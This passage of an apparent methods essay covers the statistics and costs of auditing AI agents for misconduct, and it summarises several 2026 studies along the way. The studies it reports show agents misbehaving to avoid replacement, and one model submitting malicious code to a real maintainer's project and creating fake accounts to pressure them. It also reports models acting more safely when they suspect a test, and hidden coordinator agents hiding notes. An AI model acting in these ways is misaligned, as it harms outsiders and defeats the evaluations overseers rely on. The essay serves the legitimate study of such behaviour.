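The regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the levels of the others. The researchers checked this for only one factor, whether the misconduct would work. They tested whether it mattered more with a stated goal, without human review or with particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant differences. They thought further tests were unpromising because interactions are harder to measure than main effects, probably smaller, and likely to average out across models and environments.

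But strategic behaviour should produce interactions. An agent trying to avoid replacement has a reason to misbehave only if it faces replacement and the misconduct would work. Suppose the misconduct rate is 10% when both conditions hold and 2% otherwise. A regression with only main effects gives each condition a positive effect and predicts a raised rate when only one holds. From that regression, the auditor can't tell this agent from one that responds to each condition separately. The reported checks did not include this pair of factors.

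The checks also had limited precision. No goal was stated in 11% of samples, and misconduct would have failed in 15%, so both conditions held in only about 41 of an average of 2,485 samples. On an additive scale, the variance of this interaction is about five times what it would be with even splits. An auditor interested in interactions should therefore use even splits wherever the behaviour is common enough.

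The 12 main effects seem to leave out much of the predictable variation in behaviour. For a few models and environments, the researchers sampled the same prompts 30 times each to estimate how predictable the behaviour was. The regression explained about half of the predictable variation on average when it included factors specific to each environment, and often much less with the 12 factors alone. Interactions may account for some of the rest, as may details that the regression ignored, such as which documents the model had to review. The transcripts are public, so other researchers can look for interactions without sending new queries.

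### Hidden coordinators and changed circumstances

A small experiment can test every combination of its factor levels. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, studied teams of five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader, and its prompts either included a long list of ethical principles or did not. This gives a 3 × 2 design, with 365 runs over two tasks.

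In the first task, a building-management system made increasingly coercive demands on the group. Fukui scored each run on a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private notes and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. Over 150 runs, leadership structure clearly affected the index (p < 0.001), and hidden coordinators produced the highest scores. The ethical principles had no clear effect, and neither did the interaction (p = 0.56). But with 25 runs per combination, the standard error on a difference between two differences is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable interaction.

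The leadership factor changed the leader's instructions as well as its visibility. The prompt told the visible leader to give instructions and make final decisions, but told the hidden coordinator to work behind the scenes. The coordinators wrote more private notes and spoke less, which directly raises the index for the whole team. Part of the effect may therefore come from the coordinators following their instructions. The workers, who did not know about the coordinator, showed a smaller effect.

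In the second task, the teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every team found at least one, whatever its structure. Fukui concludes that tests of output can miss changes in the agents' internal states. A simpler explanation is that the task was too easy to show any difference. Word counts are also only indirect evidence about internal states.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, studied agents that could finish a task with either a compliant tool or a harmful one. They started from a high-pressure baseline, with high stakes, an explicit goal, moderate resistance from the environment and no mention of ethics or liability. They then changed one feature at a time:

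| Change from the baseline | Runs ending in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Low stakes | 88.2% |
| Environment rejects harmful actions outright | 64.1% |
| Environment gives only minor warnings | 98.7% |
| Goal implied instead of stated | 44.2% |
| Utilitarian ethics in the prompt | 98.7% |
| Rule-based ethics in the prompt | 65.6% |
| Virtue ethics in the prompt | 92.9% |
| Agent responsible for the outcome | 57.6% |
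| User responsible for the outcome | 76.9% |

The five features allow 216 combinations, and this plan covers 11. It can't show whether implying the goal would still help when the environment gives only minor warnings. Adding the two changes in percentage points predicts a rate of about 73%, while multiplying their odds ratios predicts about 96%. The auditor would have to test both changes together to find out which prediction is closer.

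Giving an agent tools can change what an auditor can measure. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models the same prompts and policies with and without tools for transferring money. Without tools, a model can only say what it would do, so the comparison mixes the effect of tools with the difference between words and actions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) compared all eight combinations of three tools. For the combination with no tools, it reused a model that answered in one attempt, without the agent's repeated steps. Every main effect and interaction is calculated using that result, so any benefit of working in steps would be mixed into all of them.

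### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during a UK AISI test of hacking skills. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge, which UK AISI had given to several models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used its model Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

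Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated tools. During long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers wrote 16 edits to the summary from just before the attack, to make clear that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They applied random sets of 0, 2, 4, ..., 16 edits, with 25 samples at each set size.

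With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking at the same rate when it resumed the task, and with all 16 edits it attacked in all 25 samples. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

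This design shows how much evidence it takes to change a model's answers or actions, but the published results don't separate the effects of the individual facts. A resolution IV design can test 16 edits in 32 runs. Sampling each run seven times would take 224 samples, one fewer than the 225 used per model. The resolution IV design could have shown which facts changed Mythos 5's answers and which ones stopped other models from attacking, but it would have revealed nothing about Mythos 5's own attacks, which the 16 edits never stopped.

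Two other choices limit what the researchers can conclude from the replay. The original summary called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words in every version, so they can't tell how much the wording contributed to the attack. The final section also combined a prohibition on attacks, a reminder that the targets were real and an instruction to undo the model's earlier actions. Testing these separately would have taken only a few more runs.

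### When the model suspects a test

Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In the April study, Järviniemi and colleagues treated these remarks as a second outcome and fitted the same regression to them. The remarks were by far the most common in the Claude 4.5 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made them in about 46% of the samples they checked, and the rate ranged from 11% in some environments to 91% in another.

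Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds that a model was suspicious, but at most doubled them. Human review and whether the misconduct would work had similar effects on suspicion but little effect on misconduct. A factor can therefore affect behaviour by changing what the model is inclined to do or whether it believes the situation is real.

These effects can cancel. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. A goal conflict raises its rate of misconduct in unsuspecting runs from 10% to 12%, but it also doubles the odds of suspicion, from 30% of runs to 46%. The overall rates are

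0.70 × 10% = 7.0% without the conflict and 0.54 × 12% ≈ 6.5% with it.

The conflict makes the model more inclined to misbehave, but the audit finds a small improvement in behavior. Discarding the runs in which the model is suspicious doesn't reliably solve this, because the remaining runs with a conflict may differ in other ways from the remaining runs without one. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how suspicion affects misconduct, but their data were inconclusive.

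The same problem complicates comparisons between models. The incident investigation also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of samples, and newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement reflects better alignment.

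Suspicion could also make misconduct more likely if a model concludes that no real person can be harmed. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of samples, and its reasoning called the tool results fabricated in 89%. The researchers still recommend treating such misconduct as evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real.

An auditor can vary how real a situation seems as one factor in the design. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) tested 21 agents in harmless-looking scenarios and found that misconduct depended strongly on the agent's persona and on how the prompt framed the scenario's reality, but little on sampling settings. A more demanding approach is to make the test hard to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) built a simulated setting whose transcripts none of the tested models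 could reliably distinguish from real use, then varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, the threat of replacement and the model's autonomy. Checking that models can't recognise any version of the test reduces the risk that a factor changes behaviour only by giving the test away.

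## How many runs does an audit need, and what do they cost?

The number of queries an audit needs depends mainly on how common the behaviour is and how small a change the auditor wants to detect. The experimental design determines how many factors the auditor can test with those same queries.

### One sample size, worked out

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a factor raises the rate of a behaviour from 5% to 10%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the factor does nothing, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of queries at each level is

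n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 432.

One factor therefore takes 864 queries, and 12 factors take the same 864 in an orthogonal two-level design. For example, the auditor can send each of 32 runs 27 times, so that every factor is present in 432 queries and absent in 432. Changing one factor at a time takes 432 queries for the starting prompt and 432 for each of 12 altered prompts, or 5,616 in all. Because all 12 comparisons use the starting prompt, the auditor can reduce the total by measuring that prompt more precisely. Sending it 860 times and each altered prompt 342 times takes about 5,000 queries, still nearly six times as many as the balanced design.

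However, the balanced design measures a factor's average effect over the settings of the other 11 factors, rather than its effect on the starting prompt. If the factor raises the rate from 5% to 10% only when some other factor is absent, the average rise is 2.5 percentage points, and the balanced design needs about 1,470 queries per level to detect it.

The other factors also affect the noise. If they raise the average rate to 20%, detecting a 5-point increase takes about 1,000 queries per level, and the balanced design's advantage shrinks from 6.5-fold to 2.8-fold. But a factor that multiplies the odds by a constant changes the rate by more percentage points when the behaviour is more common. Going from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by 2.1. Around an average of 20%, the same odds ratio separates rates of about 14% and 26%, a difference that takes only about 180 queries per level to detect.

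None of these figures corrects for testing 12 factors. If no factor has any effect, 12 independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 12, which raises the requirement to about 760 queries per level for either plan. In a first screen, the auditor can skip the correction and retest whatever looks significant. Missed effects are harder to fix, and with 80% power for each factor, an audit with five real effects has only about a one-in-three chance of finding them all.

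Interactions can take more queries to detect than main effects. Suppose a factor's effect is 5 points larger when a second factor is present. Wu defines the interaction as half that difference, or 2.5 points, so detecting it takes about four times as many queries as detecting a 5-point main effect at similar rates.

### When to repeat a run

Two replies to the same run tend to resemble each other, because they share the same wording and the same combination of factors. Let ρ be the correlation between them that the main effects don't explain. Sending each run m times then multiplies the variance of an estimate by roughly

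1 + (m − 1)ρ,

compared with sending the same number of queries to different runs. With ρ = 0.05 and 27 queries per run, the variance is 2.3 times as large, so 864 queries are worth about 376 independent ones.

Repeating a run makes sense when a new one is expensive to prepare. If preparing a run costs a and each query costs b, the most efficient number of queries per run is

m = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

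Suppose each new scenario takes $20 worth of time to write and check, and ρ is again 0.05. The auditor should then run each scenario about 138 times if a run costs 2 cents, but only once or twice if it costs $168. A few repeats are still useful for estimating the noise, and an auditor who cares about one particular prompt, such as the one a company has deployed, has to repeat it.

### Samples from one scenario

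Even a perfectly balanced design can give false confidence if its queries come from only a few scenarios. Running every scenario with and without the factor cancels differences in the scenarios' overall rates, but not differences in the factor's effect from one scenario to another.

Suppose the effect averages 5 points but varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 864 queries, the sampling error alone is about 1.8 points. Spreading the queries over 12 scenarios adds an error of 5/√12 ≈ 1.4 points, which lowers the power from 80% to about 59%. With three scenarios, the power is about 31%, and unlimited queries would raise it only to about 41%. Both figures are too high, because the auditor must also estimate the variation between scenarios from only three effects. Doubling the queries and using 16 scenarios would restore the power to about 80%.

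This problem arises only if the auditor wants to generalise beyond the scenarios tested. The UK AISI study of 12 factors, for example, can give very precise results for its six basic scenarios and still leave much doubt about a seventh.

### When the behaviour is rare

The table shows the queries needed to detect a doubling of the rate, with 12 factors, 80% power and no correction for multiple tests:

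| Rate without and with the factor | Balanced design | One factor at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 160 | 1,000 |
| 5% and 10% | 860 | 5,600 |
| 1% and 2% | 4,600 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 47,000 | 306,000 |

The balanced design is 6.5 times as efficient in every row. But a 1% behaviour requires 5.4 times as many queries as a 5% behaviour, which offsets most of that gain. If 864 queries produce no cases, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below about 0.35%.

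Scoring replies on a graded scale can help more than improving the design. If the auditor scores how far each reply goes towards the behaviour, and a factor moves that score by half a standard deviation, about 63 queries per level are enough to detect the effect. But the score has to track the behaviour. For example, a factor that makes replies slightly more evasive may not change how often the model lies outright.

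### A prompt audit and an agent audit

According to Popular AI's *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's list prices in early September 2026 were:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $4 | $10 |
| Cached input | $0.40 | $1 |
| Output | $20 | $50 |

A query with 3,000 input tokens and a 300-token reply costs 1.8 cents on GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.5 cents on GPT-6 Astra. If the model also writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, which are billed as output, the cost on GPT-5.6 Sol rises to 7.8 cents.

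An agent's attempt at a long task costs thousands of times as much. In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AI agents try to break into. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest cost about $50. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429.

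Here is what the two kinds of audit would cost for 12 factors, using GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning for the prompts and $168 per attempt for the agent:

| Plan | Prompt audit | Agent audit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 runs, once each | $0.58 | $5,400 |
| Balanced design, 864 samples | $16 | $145,000 |
| One factor at a time, 5,616 samples | $101 | $943,000 |

In the prompt audit, the balanced design saves $85, which is probably less than the cost of an expert's time to plan it. The saving is larger if people have to read the replies, because at a minute each, 864 replies take about 14 hours and 5,616 take about 94. In the agent audit, the balanced design saves about $800,000, though most auditors couldn't afford either plan. The actual cost could be higher, because a few very long attempts can push the mean cost well above the median.

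An agent audit therefore needs to measure an outcome that gives more information per attempt than success or failure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, so its success rate could not have shown whether any factor made the task easier. Time taken would have been more informative, since it ranged from 5.3 hours to well over the median of 15.4 hours. With 32 attempts in a balanced design, an auditor would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a factor that shifts the time (or its logarithm) by one standard deviation. The 32 attempts would cost about $5,400, compared with about $35,000 for changing one factor at a time.

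These prices will soon be out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls by 66% per quarter at first, slowing to 32% per quarter after two years. Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark but 3.2-fold on another.

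If the price of agent tasks falls 13-fold a year, as it has for benchmark questions, repeating the $145,000 audit one year later on a model of equal ability would cost about $11,000. But an auditor usually has to test a new model before or soon after its release, when it is most expensive. Falling prices reduce the cost of judges and other supporting models more, because these don't have to be the newest.

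### Where the varied text sits

A language model processes text from left to right, so what it computes for the start of a prompt doesn't depend on what follows. Providers can cache these results and charge less when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. At the prices above, cached input costs a tenth as much as new input.

Suppose each prompt contains 20,000 tokens of fixed documents and 1,000 tokens of varied instructions, and each reply has 300 tokens. If the instructions come first, a new run on GPT-5.6 Sol costs 9 cents, because the cache only covers text before the first changed word. If they come last, it costs 1.8 cents. This fivefold saving is almost as large as the saving from the balanced design. But moving the instructions may change how a model responds, so an auditor testing a deployed prompt should keep its original order.

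Repeating a prompt gets the cache discount without any reordering, because the whole prompt is already in the cache. With the instructions first, 32 prompts sent 27 times each would cost about $15, while 864 different prompts would cost about $78. The repeats have 2.3 times the variance if ρ is 0.05, but still give more than twice as much precision per dollar. This assumes each prompt stays in the cache between rounds, so the auditor should send the rounds close together.

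When the factors are passages spread throughout a long context, caching helps leave-one-out more than random masking. Each leave-one-out prompt matches the full context up to the deleted passage, so the model can reuse the cached computation for that part. For 100 passages, this cuts the text the model has to process from 10,000 passages to 5,050, though *AttriBoT* found that the actual speed-up was about 1.6-fold rather than twofold. A random mask usually deletes one of the first few passages, so caching saves almost nothing. But each random mask keeps only half the context, so the model still processes only about 5,000 passages for 100 masks.

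An auditor can sometimes reuse answers too. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) measures how much each ambiguous phrase in a question adds to the uncertainty of the answer. Three phrases with two readings each give 27 possible prompts, because each phrase can have either reading or stay ambiguous. The method queries only the eight prompts with every phrase clarified and calculates the other 19 results by averaging. This shortcut depends on treating an ambiguous phrase as an average of its readings, but a model may assume one of them.

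### Smaller models and larger blocks

*AttriBoT* combines caching with two approximations that make leave-one-out much faster:

- **A stand-in model.** A smaller model from the same family reads the large model's reply and calculates how much each deletion lowers that reply's probability. The large model doesn't have to process the altered contexts.
- **Hierarchical search.** The auditor deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps those with the highest scores, and then deletes single sentences from the shortened context.

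In a context of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, deleting each sentence in turn makes the model process 100 × 99 = 9,900 sentences. Deleting each paragraph in turn takes 10 × 90 = 900, and then testing the 20 sentences in the best two paragraphs, with only those paragraphs in the context, takes 20 × 19 = 380. The two-step search processes 1,280 sentences in total, so it is nearly eight times faster.

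The researchers tested these methods on questions about documents, with Llama 3.1 70B as the main target. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter stand-in correlated at 0.94 with the target's own scores, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Together, the methods were up to 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and could score a context 30 times faster than the target could write its reply.

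A few very large scores can dominate a correlation, so a high correlation can hide mistakes about individual sentences. A list of ten sentences or paragraphs, picked using the 8-billion-parameter model for checking on the target, missed 15% of those with outstandingly high scores on the target. It is safer to use the stand-in to draw up a generous shortlist and then test it on the target.

*AttriBoT* also matched the target's leave-one-out scores using far less compute than ContextCite. That comparison favours *AttriBoT*, because ContextCite estimates effects with about half the context missing, while leave-one-out removes one piece at a time. Like leave-one-out, all the methods in *AttriBoT* can miss repeated facts, so the search may discard both copies in the first round.

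Stand-ins are riskier for studying a model's tendencies, because the same factor can push two models in opposite directions. The order to obey did this with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weaker model may also be unable to do the task. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so its runs could not show what makes the network easier for its successors to break into.

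### Fewer queries or less waiting

Adaptive schemes use fewer queries but take longer, because the auditor has to wait for each result. In the search for two causes among 128 passages, binary splitting took 14 tests, and random groups sent in a single batch took 23. If each test took 15.4 hours and cost $168, binary splitting would cost about $2,400 and last nine days. The single batch would cost about $3,900 and could finish in a day or two. For prompts that take a few seconds, the delay hardly matters, although adaptive Shapley methods also need computing time between runs.

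A compromise is to repeat the same balanced batch and check after each one whether to stop. Yu and colleagues simulated this with up to eight batches of 32 observations. When the effects were too small to matter, it stopped after 1.4 batches on average, or about 45 observations instead of the maximum 256. A version that redirected later batches towards the effect estimated so far took 5.4 batches.

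They also prove that, when the direction of the effect is unknown, redirecting the batches cannot improve the worst case in large samples, because favouring one direction weakens the evidence about the others. An auditor who knows which direction to test can do better by concentrating the runs there. The proof assumes a linear response with normally distributed errors, so it applies only approximately to counts of rare behaviours. Their stopping rule also saves no runs on factors that matter.

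### The methods side by side

The figures for 12 factors assume the audit counts replies to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, except for binary splitting, which needs a behaviour that a cause reliably switches on. The figures for 100 passages assume log-probabilities and one query per run, except for binary splitting, which needs only a yes-or-no result.

| Method | Queries for 12 factors | Queries for 100 passages | What it assumes | What it can miss |
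|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (leave-one-out) | 5,600 | 101 | The starting prompt is the one that matters | Repeated information, and effects that appear only in other settings |
| Leave-one-out by blocks, then sentences or passages | Little use | 32, with ten blocks of ten | A block's effect is close to the sum of its parts' effects | Repeated information, and anything in a discarded block |
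| Balanced design with foldover | 860 | 208 | Interactions among three or more parts are small | Which pairs interact, and effects that cancel on average |
| Resolution V design | 860, over 256 runs | More than 5,000 | Interactions among three or more parts are small | Combinations of three or more parts |
| Random masking, main effects only | 880, with a new mask each time | 32 to 256 | Few passages matter, and their effects add up | Interactions, and facts with many copies |
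| Random masking with boosted trees | Little use | About 2,000 | Interactions accompany main effects | Pairs with no main effects |
| Binary splitting, two causes | 8 | 14, or about 140 if replies vary | Causes are few, and each is enough alone | Causes that work only together, and causes that other text suppresses |
| Shapley values, sampled | 1,200, plus the full and empty prompts | About 1,000 | The auditor wants to divide a total among the parts | How the parts combine |
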